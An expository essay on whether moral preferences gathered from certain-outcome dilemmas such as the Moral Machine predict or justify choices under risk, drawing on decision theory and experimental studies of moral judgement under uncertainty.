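# Do moral preferences elicited under certainty transfer to decisions under risk?

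## What is asked under certainty and what acting under risk requires

Moral preferences are people's views about which of several acts or outcomes is morally better. Researchers usually collect them with dilemmas. The best known is the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. There is no chance that anyone will jump clear or that the switch will jam. A moral choice like this, where the result of each option is certain, is a certain-outcome dilemma.

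People and machines seldom act under certainty. A treatment helps some patients and not others, a swerving car may or may not hit the barrier, and the decision-maker knows at best how likely each outcome is. Researchers nonetheless build and test AI systems using people's answers to dilemmas whose outcomes are certain, so it matters whether those answers still hold when outcomes are only probable.

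### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a team led from the MIT Media Lab opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Visitors saw two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, one showing what would happen if it stayed on course and the other what would happen if it swerved. They clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one scenario, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

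The scenarios varied nine factors. Six concerned who the potential victims were: humans or pets, many or few, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, of higher or lower social status. The other three were whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group. Each session had 13 scenarios, two for each of the first six factors and one entirely random, with the other three factors mixed in throughout. This design allowed about 26 million scenarios, excluding the random ones. About 2.3 million people made 39.61 million decisions.

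Awad and colleagues computed for each factor how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else that varied. The probability of sparing the young was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing the old. The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were about as strong.

The main part of the site gives no probabilities. The software had three icons for a character's fate, a skull for death, a cross for injury and a question mark for "unknown", but Awad and colleagues used the cross and question mark only in a separate mode where visitors designed their own scenarios. In their discussion, they call the certainty of the outcomes "technologically unrealistic" but say it was necessary to keep the project tractable. That is easy to believe, since giving each of the two groups just five possible chances of death would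 have multiplied the 26 million scenarios by 25. They also note at the start of the paper that in the more common cases, where harm is possible but not inevitable, cars will have to divide the risk of harm among the people on the road, but the site collected no data on those decisions.

The design is still in use. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presented language models with 10,000 scenarios built from the same nine factors and measured how far the models' preferences were from the human ones.

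### From comparisons to training data

To act on people's moral choices, a machine needs a way to turn them into decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using about 18 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people. They described each outcome by its features, such as the number and age of the victims, and learned from each person's choices how heavily that person weighs each feature. They then combined the individual models into one that represents society as a whole. As *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes the procedure, a car facing a crash would list the features of each alternative, multiply them by the learned weights, add up the results and choose the alternative with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues meant this only as a last resort, for when every technical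 way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law gives no answer.

Since every death in those comparisons was certain, the weights contain no information about how much a 30% chance of death should count. Noothigattu and colleagues warn against another misreading of such weights in a footnote about similar work on kidney patients. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, that does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much. The share would be the same if ninety people in a hundred each leaned only slightly towards the young patient.

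With language models, the systems behind chatbots, there are more steps between people's comparisons and the resulting behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard method. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between pieces of text and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to give the preferred text the higher score. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that these preferences usually come from showing someone two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. Developers then have the first model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert notes that this is now only one part of the training that follows a model's first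 pass over large amounts of text.

Moral examples fit this format readily. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives one from the Moral Stories dataset. Jerry is late for work and cannot find his toothbrush, but his partner's is in the bathroom. In the text marked "chosen", he buys a new toothbrush, gets to work on time and receives a compliment on his teeth. In the text marked "rejected", he uses his partner's, she finds out, and she ends the relationship. Both texts present their outcomes as certain, and neither gives a probability that she finds out. A reward model that fits this pair scores the first text above the second, but nobody could tell from the pair alone whether the second scored lower because of the act or its unlucky consequence.

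Other datasets leave out the odds instead of fixing them at 100%. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) had a language model write 12,000 two-option dilemmas and used them to train small models to put one value above another. In one dilemma, a teenager must decide whether to tell the parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. Keeping the secret would give the sibling "an opportunity to improve", but nothing in the story indicates how likely the improvement is. The correct answer is a single letter that depends only on which value is meant to take priority.

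Sometimes people report how strongly they feel, but researchers discard this information when they process the data. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, merged three collections of moral judgements into training data. One collection contains ratings of actions from 1 to 5. Zeng and Mai turned the 1s and 2s into "wrong" and the 4s and 5s into "right", and dropped the 3s.

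In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of sensitive prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It notes as a limitation that participants judged differences in behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Participants also rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these ratings in *CoVal* and treat the size of a rating as a measure of how much the person cares. The ratings give more information than a ranking, but someone who gives one criterion an 8 and another a 4 has not said that a 50% chance of meeting the first is as good as meeting the second for sure.

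### Risk, ambiguity and a rescue

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a self-driving car that must decide whether to change lanes on an ordinary street. The car is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead. Based on her recent behaviour, it estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and it is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear.

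Decision theorists, who study how to choose well when results are uncertain, would call each of the car's options a gamble (or lottery), meaning an option that leads to different outcomes with stated probabilities. The chooser faces risk when the probabilities are known, and ambiguity when they are unknown or known only roughly. Real cases often fall between the two. The car's 70% is given as a single number but estimated from a stranger's mannerisms, and Goodall notes that figures of this kind sometimes come from educated guesses.

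The simplest way to compare gambles is by expected value: multiply the size of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Goodall's illustration is a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is one life, the same as for an accident that is certain to kill one person. (Risk analysts often use the word "risk" for this product itself, which is a different sense from the one above.)

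Now suppose that 50 people are trapped and a rescuer has two plans. The first saves 45 of them for sure. The second has a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving none. The second plan's expected value is

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 45,

exactly what the first plan delivers with certainty. Nearly everyone agrees on how the outcomes rank: 50 saved is better than 45, and 45 is better than none. But that ranking does not say which plan to choose. One person takes the sure 45, because a one-in-ten chance of losing everybody is too terrible. Another takes the gamble, because the first plan gives up on five people from the start, and a third is happy to toss a coin between the plans. These three people differ in their risk attitude, that is, in whether they prefer, avoid or are indifferent to a gamble compared with a sure option of the same expected value.

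A survey in the style of the Moral Machine would not tell them apart. It would ask whether to save 50 or 45, 45 or none, 50 or none, and all three would give the same three answers. More respondents would not help, because the differences between these people only show when one of the options is a gamble. (Decision theorists, for the same reason, use choices between gambles to put numbers on how good outcomes are.)

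The options in the rescue case can be compared by lives saved. When the people at risk differ, we also need to know how much one life counts relative to another, as an article on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, pointed out on the day the Moral Machine results appeared. Suppose a car must either crash, killing its elderly passenger, or swerve and kill an infant. From the survey, we would predict that most people would spare the infant. But suppose instead that swerving has a 10% chance of killing the infant, while not swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger. If we multiply weights by probabilities, the car should swerve as long as the infant's life counts for less than five times the passenger's. The survey shows that people lean towards the infant, so the ratio is presumably above one for most of them, but nobody asked them whether it is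 above or below five. Even if a designer knew the ratio, multiplying it by the probabilities would assume that people are neutral about risk.

### Two questions about transfer

Preferences transfer from certainty to risk if what people say about outcomes that are certain correctly predicts, or properly guides, choices between uncertain ones. Whether it predicts those choices and whether it should guide them are separate questions that need different kinds of evidence.

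The descriptive question is whether moral preferences elicited under certainty predict choices under risk. For example, would people who would divert a tram to save five people, killing one, still divert it if the five had some chance of getting out of the way? An experimenter can test this by presenting both versions to people and counting their answers.

The normative question is whether a system acting under risk may be guided by people's answers about certain outcomes, and response data alone cannot settle it. Suppose people turn down the gamble in the rescue case because they misjudge what a 10% chance means, and would change their minds on reflection. Their answers about certain outcomes would then fail to predict their choices under risk, but a designer could reasonably keep the ranking and handle the probabilities some other way. Conversely, a rule could predict people's risky choices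 perfectly and reproduce all of their mistakes. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues more generally that a model of how people reach a decision does not show that the decision is ethical, and applies this to research that used Moral Machine responses to infer how much people value different victims.

Some critics doubt that the public's preferences should count at all. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine "useless" and complained that majorities are not necessarily right. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) reply that individual moral philosophers are not necessarily right either, and that lawmakers can properly take public preferences into account without being bound by them. That seems right to me, but it doesn't settle whether preferences elicited under certainty transfer to decisions under risk.

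A public that has spoken about certain deaths has not yet said how to share out small chances of death.

The most common complaint about the data is that real decisions are never made under certainty. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, found this complaint in almost every critical discussion of survey research on self-driving cars. Goodall points out that experts can confidently predict the results of only the most catastrophic crashes, and that the results of other crashes depend heavily on who is in the car, since a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Some philosophers go further and argue that moral judgements under risk are categorically different from judgements under certainty. If so, answers to trolley problems would be a poor guide to decisions in real traffic, even if every respondent had thought hard about them.

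Defenders of dilemmas with certain outcomes have a reasonable reply, part of which Goodall accepts. Stipulating the outcomes lets a researcher change one feature at a time and see which features people respond to. It also exposes bad rules. If a car that always minimises expected harm had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair. Paulo and colleagues report a related defence, that a stable contrast between people's responses to two similar cases can be informative even when both cases are far-fetched. This works for features that vary between the cases, such as the age or number of the victims. Probability does not vary in the Moral Machine, so the contrasts there cannot show what difference it makes. Critics cannot use the same data to show that it makes a categorical difference either. To find out, researchers have to pose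 the same dilemma with certain and with uncertain outcomes and compare the answers.

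## Why a ranking of certain outcomes does not settle choices between gambles

The three rescuers ranked the outcomes in the same order but disagreed about the gamble, and none of them made a logical mistake. Decision theorists can state precisely what the shared ranking leaves out.

### Numbers that record only an order

If someone can rank a set of outcomes from worst to best, their ranking can always be represented by numbers that rise as the outcomes improve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls such numbers ordinal utilities. They represent only the order, so 0, 1 and 1,000 describe the rescuers' ranking as well as 0, 45 and 50 do.

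Numbers that only rank outcomes can't be averaged to compare gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But numbering the best outcome 10 instead of 5 would keep the same order and raise the second gamble's average to 5, making that gamble look better.

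To compare gambles, we need cardinal utilities, which are numbers that reflect the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose you rank three holiday destinations, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. That ranking doesn't show whether you like Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or only slightly more than Amsterdam. To find out, someone can offer you a choice between Bangkok for sure and a gamble that sends you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until you have no preference. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926.

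### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday method assumes that a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this follows from four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
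- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble with some chance of B and otherwise C is at least as good as one with the same chance of A and otherwise C. Whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them.

A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The holiday utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Comparing one person's utilities with another's therefore requires a further assumption.

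The theorem applies to preferences between gambles, so answers to questions about certain outcomes are not enough to apply it, however many there are.

Not everyone accepts the axioms. Many people say they would not accept any chance of dying, however small, for $10, which conflicts with Continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Similarly, someone may insist that saving a dog could never justify any risk to a child, yet put children at a small risk by driving the dog to the vet past a school.

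Independence has a more famous problem, which the economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953. Suppose one of 100 numbered tickets will be drawn. You can have $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, or take a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the sure $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people now choose the $2,500 gamble. Only the part that the two options share has changed, so Independence rules out the switch, and no utility function fits both choices. A common explanation is that people care much more about avoiding a small risk of getting nothing when they could have a sure gain than when they might get nothing anyway. If that is right, part of the appeal of a sure outcome is its certainty, and a survey that offers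 only sure outcomes cannot measure that part.

### Three utility functions for one rescue

The rescue case comes from Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, where the rescuer is a ship's captain in a storm. Suppose the three rescuers do satisfy all four axioms. Let *n* be the number of people saved, and give each rescuer a different utility function.

| Utility of saving *n* people | 45 for sure | 90% chance of 50 | Preferred plan | Chance of saving all 50 that would match the sure 45 |
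|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 45 | 45 | neither | 90% |
| √*n* | 6.71 | 6.36 | sure rescue | about 95% |
| *n*² | 2,025 | 2,250 | gamble | 81% |

In the second row, for example, the sure rescue has a utility of √45 ≈ 6.71, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 × √50 + 0.1 × √0 ≈ 6.36. Utilities can be compared only within a row. All three functions rise with every additional life, so the rescuers would give identical answers to every dilemma about numbers of people saved when the outcomes are certain.

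These three are not the only possibilities. For any chance between 0 and 100%, some utility function rises with every life saved and makes that chance of saving all 50 exactly as good as saving 45 for sure. So even if a person ranked every number of survivors from 0 to 50 and accepted every axiom, they might still refuse the gamble at a 99% chance of success or take it at 1%. Asking them about a single gamble would tell us more. If someone prefers the sure rescue when the gamble has a 90% chance of success, then saving 45 has more than nine tenths of the utility of saving 50 for that person, taking the utility of saving nobody as zero.

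### Asking how strongly people prefer an outcome

An obvious fix is to ask people how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The ratings in CoVal are a step in this direction. If people can report these differences directly, asking them about gambles may not be necessary.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) gives an example about oranges. If you are indifferent between three oranges for sure and a coin toss for eight oranges or none, economists would normally call you risk averse, because you would accept three oranges in place of a gamble with an expected value of four. But perhaps going from no oranges to three is worth as much to you as going from three to eight. In that case, you are indifferent because you value each extra orange less than the one before, and you have no aversion to risk itself.

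Dyer and Sarin therefore distinguish two functions. A measurable value function represents strength of preference between certain outcomes, so a larger difference in value means a stronger preference. A utility function, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, represents choices between gambles. A person's relative risk attitude is how the two functions differ. In the example, three oranges is halfway in value between none and eight. Someone who considers the gamble worth three oranges is relatively risk neutral, and someone who considers it worth only two is relatively risk averse. Someone who considers it worth three and a half is relatively risk seeking, but still risk averse in the ordinary sense because three and a half is less than the gamble's average of four.

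If all three rescuers say that every life adds the same value, so that saving the last five people adds one ninth of what saving the first 45 does, their value functions are identical. They can still have the three different utility functions in the table. The second rescuer thinks that the 50th life matters as much as the first, but also hates to gamble with lives. Measuring strength of preference would keep us from mistaking declining value for caution, but we still could not infer which plan each rescuer prefers.

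Strength of preference is also hard to measure. Dyer and Sarin review three methods. One is to infer it from choices between gambles, which assumes what is at issue. Another is to ask how much people would pay to exchange one outcome for another. This works only if differences in value between outcomes do not depend on how much money the person has, and differences in value between amounts of money do not depend on the outcome. It also seems especially awkward when the outcomes are deaths. The third is to ask people directly and trust their introspection, but no observed choice can confirm their answers.

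Dyer and Sarin cite a defender of the first method, the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that preferences between gambles should depend only on how strongly people feel about the outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this because none of the axioms for strength of preference involves risk. Sarin worked out that the first method is valid only if, roughly, your ranking of two improvements that would happen only in good weather does not depend on what would happen in bad weather.

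A rescuer who cares about the guaranteed number of survivors, meaning the number who will survive whatever the weather, would reject Sarin's condition. Suppose 20 people would survive in bad weather. Raising the number of good-weather survivors from 0 to 20 then raises the guaranteed number by 20, while raising it from 20 to 50 adds nothing to the guaranteed number. If 50 people would survive in bad weather, the first improvement raises the guaranteed number by 20 and the second raises it by 30. Sarin's condition is not among von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, or among those of Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases without given probabilities.

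### One concept of utility or two

Some decision theorists think it was a mistake to separate value from utility. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, argues for a single utility that has meaning before risk is introduced and also applies to decisions under risk. He compares it to mass, which became central to physics only once different ways of measuring it gave the same result. Wakker objects that nobody can observe the value function, that every known violation of expected utility also counts against the theory built on it, and that some apparent differences between value and utility may come from measurement error or from how people treat probabilities.

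This was a minority view for decades. As Wakker recounts, Kenneth Arrow denied that the utilities inferred from gambles measure "some intrinsic amount of good", and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed as a common fallacy the idea that these utilities represent strength of preference.

The best evidence for Wakker's side is an experiment by Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*. They asked 47 students in France about sums from 5,000 francs (a little over $800) upwards. In one task, which involved no risk, students named a series of amounts that rose in steps that felt equally large. In another, they built a similar series by choosing between gambles whose probabilities never changed, so any distortion of the probabilities would cancel out. The two series stayed close. The sixth step averaged about 30,200 francs in the first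 task and 26,800 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In a further task, 34 of the students considered a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the top amount in the second series and otherwise 5,000 francs. On average, they found about 13,300 francs for sure just as good. If students maximise expected utility, that sum must be two thirds of the way up the utility scale. But in the series of gambles with fixed probabilities, even the halfway point was higher, at about 14,200 francs. Abdellaoui and his co-authors then corrected for probability weighting, using an earlier finding that people typically treat a two-thirds chance as if it were about 51%. After this correction, the differences between the methods were no longer significant.

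Even if this result carried over from francs to lives, it would not be enough to predict moral choices under risk. People's reports about certain outcomes would then reveal the utilities they use under risk, but predicting their choices would also require knowing how they weigh probabilities, which we cannot learn from questions about certain outcomes. The correction to 51% itself came from studies of risky choice. The experiment also used hypothetical sums and found agreement only in group averages. Finding no significant difference among a few dozen respondents whose answers were noisy is weaker evidence than finding that two measures match.

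Two later experiments, however, found that the utilities people use under risk differed from, and were uncorrelated with, those they use when choosing between earlier and later outcomes (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013, *Is there one unifying concept of utility*). Utility was more curved under risk. Choices over time are not the same as reports of strength of preference, so these experiments do not refute the 2007 result, but they are a reason not to substitute one kind of utility for another without checking.

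The theoretical dispute continues. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, describes von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as a hybrid of a person's welfare and their attitude to risk in welfare, a view close to Dyer and Sarin's. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist*, doubts that the utility that remains after correcting for probability weighting measures what its proponents intend.

### What would make the transfer valid

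Answers about certain outcomes would determine every choice between gambles with known probabilities if researchers had measured how much people value those outcomes, if people's utility under risk equalled that value, and if people maximised expected utility. The Moral Machine does not measure how much people value the outcomes, so it does not meet the first condition.

A popular shortcut for decisions about numbers of lives is to assume that moral utility is a linear function of the number of people saved. Yeo knows of no explicit argument for moral risk neutrality, the view that either rescue is permissible, but notes that it follows from expected utility theory if this assumption holds. Yeo finds linearity especially plausible when many lives are at stake, and cites the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Otsuka. Anyone who assumes linearity can count survivors instead of measuring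 strength of preference about numbers.

The shortcut requires utility to be linear. This assumption is easy to confuse with the more modest claim that the 50th life has as much value as the first. Most people would probably agree with that claim, but so does the second rescuer in the table, whose utility is not linear.

Several philosophers and decision theorists reject the conclusion. Ralph Keeney suggests there may be a duty to guard against the worst outcome, which favours the sure rescue. Lara Buchak's argument that we should be cautious when we do not know how the people affected feel about risk also favours the sure rescue. Frances Kamm's appeal to solidarity favours the gamble, because the gamble gives up on nobody from the start. All of them could agree with the rescuers' ranking of the outcomes.

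The shortcut also fails when the potential victims differ, as in the choice between endangering an infant and endangering an elderly passenger. A designer could count every life the same, and the arithmetic would then favour swerving towards the infant. But this would discard the preference for the young that the Moral Machine found.

A designer might nonetheless adopt linear utility as a policy, whatever the respondents' attitudes to risk. The designer can defend that policy on moral grounds, but not by appeal to the respondents' answers. Thoma similarly criticizes economists who correct people's choices by imposing risk neutrality on them, and regards such correction as a more problematic kind of paternalism than helping people pursue their own goals.

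### When the ranking is enough

In some choices none of this matters. Suppose a storm may or may not ease before a rescue. Plan A saves 50 people if it eases and 10 if it does not, while plan B saves 45 and 5. Plan A is better in both cases, and decision theorists say that it dominates plan B. If *p* is the probability that the storm eases and *u* is any utility function that rises with the number saved, then

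*p* × *u*(50) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(10) > *p* × *u*(45) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(5),

because 50 is better than 45 and 10 is better than 5. Nobody needs to know the shape of *u* or the value of *p*, so the argument also works under ambiguity. It does require that the choice of plan has no effect on the weather, that a given number of survivors is equally good in either weather, and that the ranking covers everything that matters morally, including fairness.

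In the original rescue, however, neither plan dominates the other, because the gamble saves more than the certain plan if it succeeds (50 against 45) and fewer if it fails (none against 45).

A ranking can also settle some choices in which bad luck might make the better option turn out worse. An 80% chance of saving 50 people is better than a 70% chance of saving the same 50, if both plans otherwise save nobody. More generally, one gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some. Even theorists who abandon expected utility take seriously the requirement to prefer the dominant gamble. Wakker recounts that an early way of modelling distorted probabilities could favour a stochastically dominated gamble, and that the economist John Quiggin developed a different model to avoid this. If a car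 can brake now or a second later and nobody is behind it, braking now lowers the chance of a serious collision without raising the chance of any other harm, so a ranking of the possible injuries is enough to settle the choice.

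## The same moral dilemma with certain and with uncertain outcomes

When neither option dominates the other, only an experiment can show whether people's answers about certain outcomes predict their answers about uncertain ones. In 2014, the psychologists Kortenkamp and Moore published an experiment that asked 140 college students whether killing one person to save many was appropriate and whether it was moral. According to Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, the certain version of the dilemmas said that an outcome "will" happen and the uncertain version said that it "might". The students rated the killing as less appropriate and less moral when the outcomes were uncertain.

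Some drop is unsurprising, since a rescue that may fail saves fewer people on average. Kortenkamp and Moore therefore ran a follow-up experiment and found that neither the lower expected value nor a desire to avoid the worst case, which in such dilemmas is presumably killing the one person and losing the others anyway, could explain the whole drop. If so, multiplying the students' answers about certain outcomes by the probabilities would have predicted too much support for killing.

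### Before and after the outcome is known

In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer (2017) made the harm uncertain instead. In one of their six dilemmas, a government considers planting genetically modified corn that could prevent a famine but may cause allergies and destroy the food chains of some animals. One group of participants judged the plan before its outcome was known, with no probabilities given. Two other groups learned that the government had planted the corn. One of these was told that the side effects had occurred, and the other that they had not. Each of the 671 people in the analysis judged only one dilemma.

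In foresight, 31% called the action morally impermissible. The figure was 43% among those who knew that the harm had occurred and 19% among those who knew that it had not. The foresight group put the chance of harm at 46% on average. If we weight the two hindsight figures by that estimate, we get

0.46 × 43% + 0.54 × 19% ≈ 30%,

which is almost exactly the 31% who objected in foresight. The match may be partly luck, because each percentage has a margin of error of about six points and the pattern did not hold in every dilemma. Still, for the group as a whole, people's judgments of the two known outcomes would have been a good guide to their judgment of the gamble.

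It would have been a worse guide to individuals. Participants also picked the most important reason for their judgment. Knowing the outcome changed the moral judgments of the 274 who said they had weighed benefits against harms, but not those of the 397 who gave another reason. It changed estimates of the probability in both groups.

The experiment also changed more than certainty, because people in the hindsight condition were judging a decision that somebody had already made. Fleischhut and colleagues told them to estimate the chance of harm as if they did not know what had happened, but knowing the outcome still affected their estimates. Those who knew of the harm put its probability at 61%, and those who knew there was none put it at 28%. Participants may therefore have condemned the government because they thought it should have seen the harm coming. *Outcome effects, moral luck and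 the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2022) supports this reading. In its ten experiments on 2,043 people, a harmful outcome made the harm seem more probable, which led participants to attribute more negligence and blame. A dilemma with certain outcomes would avoid this problem if people judged it before the decision was made.

### When people prefer the uncertain act

Song, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Moral judgments under uncertainty*, seem at first to contradict Kortenkamp and Moore. They expected people to prefer a certain result from doing nothing to an uncertain result from acting, but found the opposite. Participants ranked three options in each of seven dilemmas. Doing nothing meant five people would certainly die. The other two options would certainly kill one person but gave the five some chance of survival, stated either exactly (e.g. 80%) or as a range (70–90%). Whether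 the chance was 80% or 50%, participants generally ranked doing nothing last.

In these cases acting also saved more people on average. In a second study with 355 people, Song and colleagues therefore cut the five's chance of survival to 20%. The expected number of deaths from acting was then

1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5,

the same as from doing nothing. People still tended to prefer acting, though less strongly, and in the trolley case and two others some of the uncertain acts came out roughly level with inaction. Song and colleagues call this a commission bias, meaning a tendency to favour action over inaction. I'm not sure that the bias is towards action as such. Doing nothing had a sure result and acting did not, so a taste for gambling when many people will otherwise die would produce the same ranking.

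Song and colleagues' findings are compatible with Kortenkamp and Moore's because they made different comparisons. Kortenkamp and Moore compared an act with certain results to the same act with uncertain results, while Song and colleagues compared an act with uncertain results to inaction. Someone who ranks the certain rescue first, the uncertain rescue second and inaction last would fit both sets of findings. Song and colleagues report in a footnote that participants showed this pattern in a pilot study that included an act certain to save the five. Participants strongly preferred that act to every other option and liked inaction least.

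The effect of uncertainty depends on what a researcher compares and on which outcome is uncertain. People have less reason to act if the rescue is uncertain, but less reason to hold back if a harmful side effect is uncertain. Kortenkamp and Moore's dilemmas use the word "might" without giving probabilities, so we can't tell from them how much either reason is weakened.

### Varying the harm and the benefit separately

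Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, supply the numbers. They describe each dilemma by its expected ratio:

expected ratio = (number the act may save × probability of saving them) ÷ (number it may kill × probability of killing them).

Killing one person for certain to save five for certain has an expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost of 5. Saving five for certain at a 1% risk of killing 100 people has the same ratio, because the expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If people judge by the expected ratio, their answers about the first act should transfer to the second.

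In a first study, 110 people read about a man named Harry who can stop a terrorist attack only by a plan that kills bystanders. They rated how confident they were that he should carry it out, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). Support rose with the ratio of people saved to people killed, from 27% of participants for killing 99 to save 100, to 48% for killing one to save two, and 80% for killing one to save 100. A fourth group read about a plan that would save two people but had a 2% chance of killing one, which also gives an expected ratio of 100, and 82% of them were in favour.

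Ryazanov and colleagues then tested whether support depended on the ratio of lives saved to lives lost or on the net number of lives saved. They compared killing one person to save two, ten to save 20, and 100 to save 200, which have the same ratio but a net gain of one, ten and 100 lives. Support did not differ significantly between these cases. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of the net number, as they acknowledge, but any such effect must be much smaller than that of the ratio.

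The two main studies used a more detailed story, in which someone has accidentally fired a missile at a house and Bob can destroy it with a rocket whose explosion endangers people in a field below. In Study 3, which kept 616 participants after an attention check, destroying the missile was certain to save the people in the house, and the chance of killing the people in the field varied from 1% to 100%. The number of people in the field fell as this chance rose, which kept the expected number of deaths constant. In Study 4, with 603 participants, the rocket was certain to kill the people in the field, and the missile had between a 1% and a 100% chance of hitting the house. The number of people in the house varied to compensate. Each participant rated one scenario, and both studies used expected ratios of 1.25, 2 and 5.

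| Stated probability | Harm uncertain (Study 3): mean rating | Benefit uncertain (Study 4): mean rating | Benefit uncertain (Study 4): would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.18 | −0.41 | 40% |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.74 | 60% |
| 20% | 2.09 | 1.02 | 66% |
| 50% | 2.12 | 1.23 | 68% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.62 | 84% |

When the harm was uncertain, its probability made no significant difference. Participants do not seem to have ignored the numbers, though. At a 1% chance of harm, their mean rating was 3.17 when 100 people were in the field and 1.58 when 400 were, with five people to save in both cases. They objected to putting more people at risk, but not to spreading the same expected number of deaths over a larger and less likely disaster. The study could have missed a small effect of probability, but not one as large as that in Study 4, which had almost the same number of participants.

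Support depended heavily on the probability of the benefit, falling from 84% for a sure benefit to 40% for a 1% chance of a benefit 100 times as large. Raising the expected number of people saved per person killed from 1.25 to 5 made much less difference, increasing support from 53% to 71%. Killing four people to save five for certain was about as popular (72%) as killing one for a 20% chance of saving 25 (70%), even though the second option is expected to save four times as many people per person killed. The last two percentages are rough because they come from groups of about 40 people.

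So people's judgments of actions that might kill someone could have been predicted from just their judgments of actions certain to kill, using the expected number of deaths. But the same method would have badly overestimated their support for killing someone to prevent an unlikely disaster.

In Study 4, Bob's rocket always worked, but it was uncertain whether the missile would have hit the house at all. At a stated chance of 1%, Bob kills people in the field even though, 99 times out of 100, nobody in the house was going to die. The results could be different if the people certainly needed rescuing but the rescue might fail, even with the same expected ratio.

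### Do people have a threshold for killing?

Ryazanov and colleagues take their results as evidence that people's judgments fit threshold deontology. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they would approve of killing 99 people to save 100. Deontologists hold that some acts can be wrong even when they produce the best results. An absolutist deontologist would refuse to kill one innocent person to save a whole city. A threshold deontologist accepts the rule against killing but thinks enough good can override it. Philosophers who defend this view usually have catastrophes in mind, but many people in these experiments seem to have far lower thresholds, which also seem to differ from person to person.

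The first study is good evidence that many people are neither consequentialists nor absolutists of these simple kinds. If everyone were one of those two types, the share in favour of Harry's plan would have been the same at every ratio, apart from chance, but it nearly tripled. Since each person saw only one scenario, the study did not show anyone crossing a threshold. The 20% who would not kill one to save 100 could be absolutists or have thresholds above 100.

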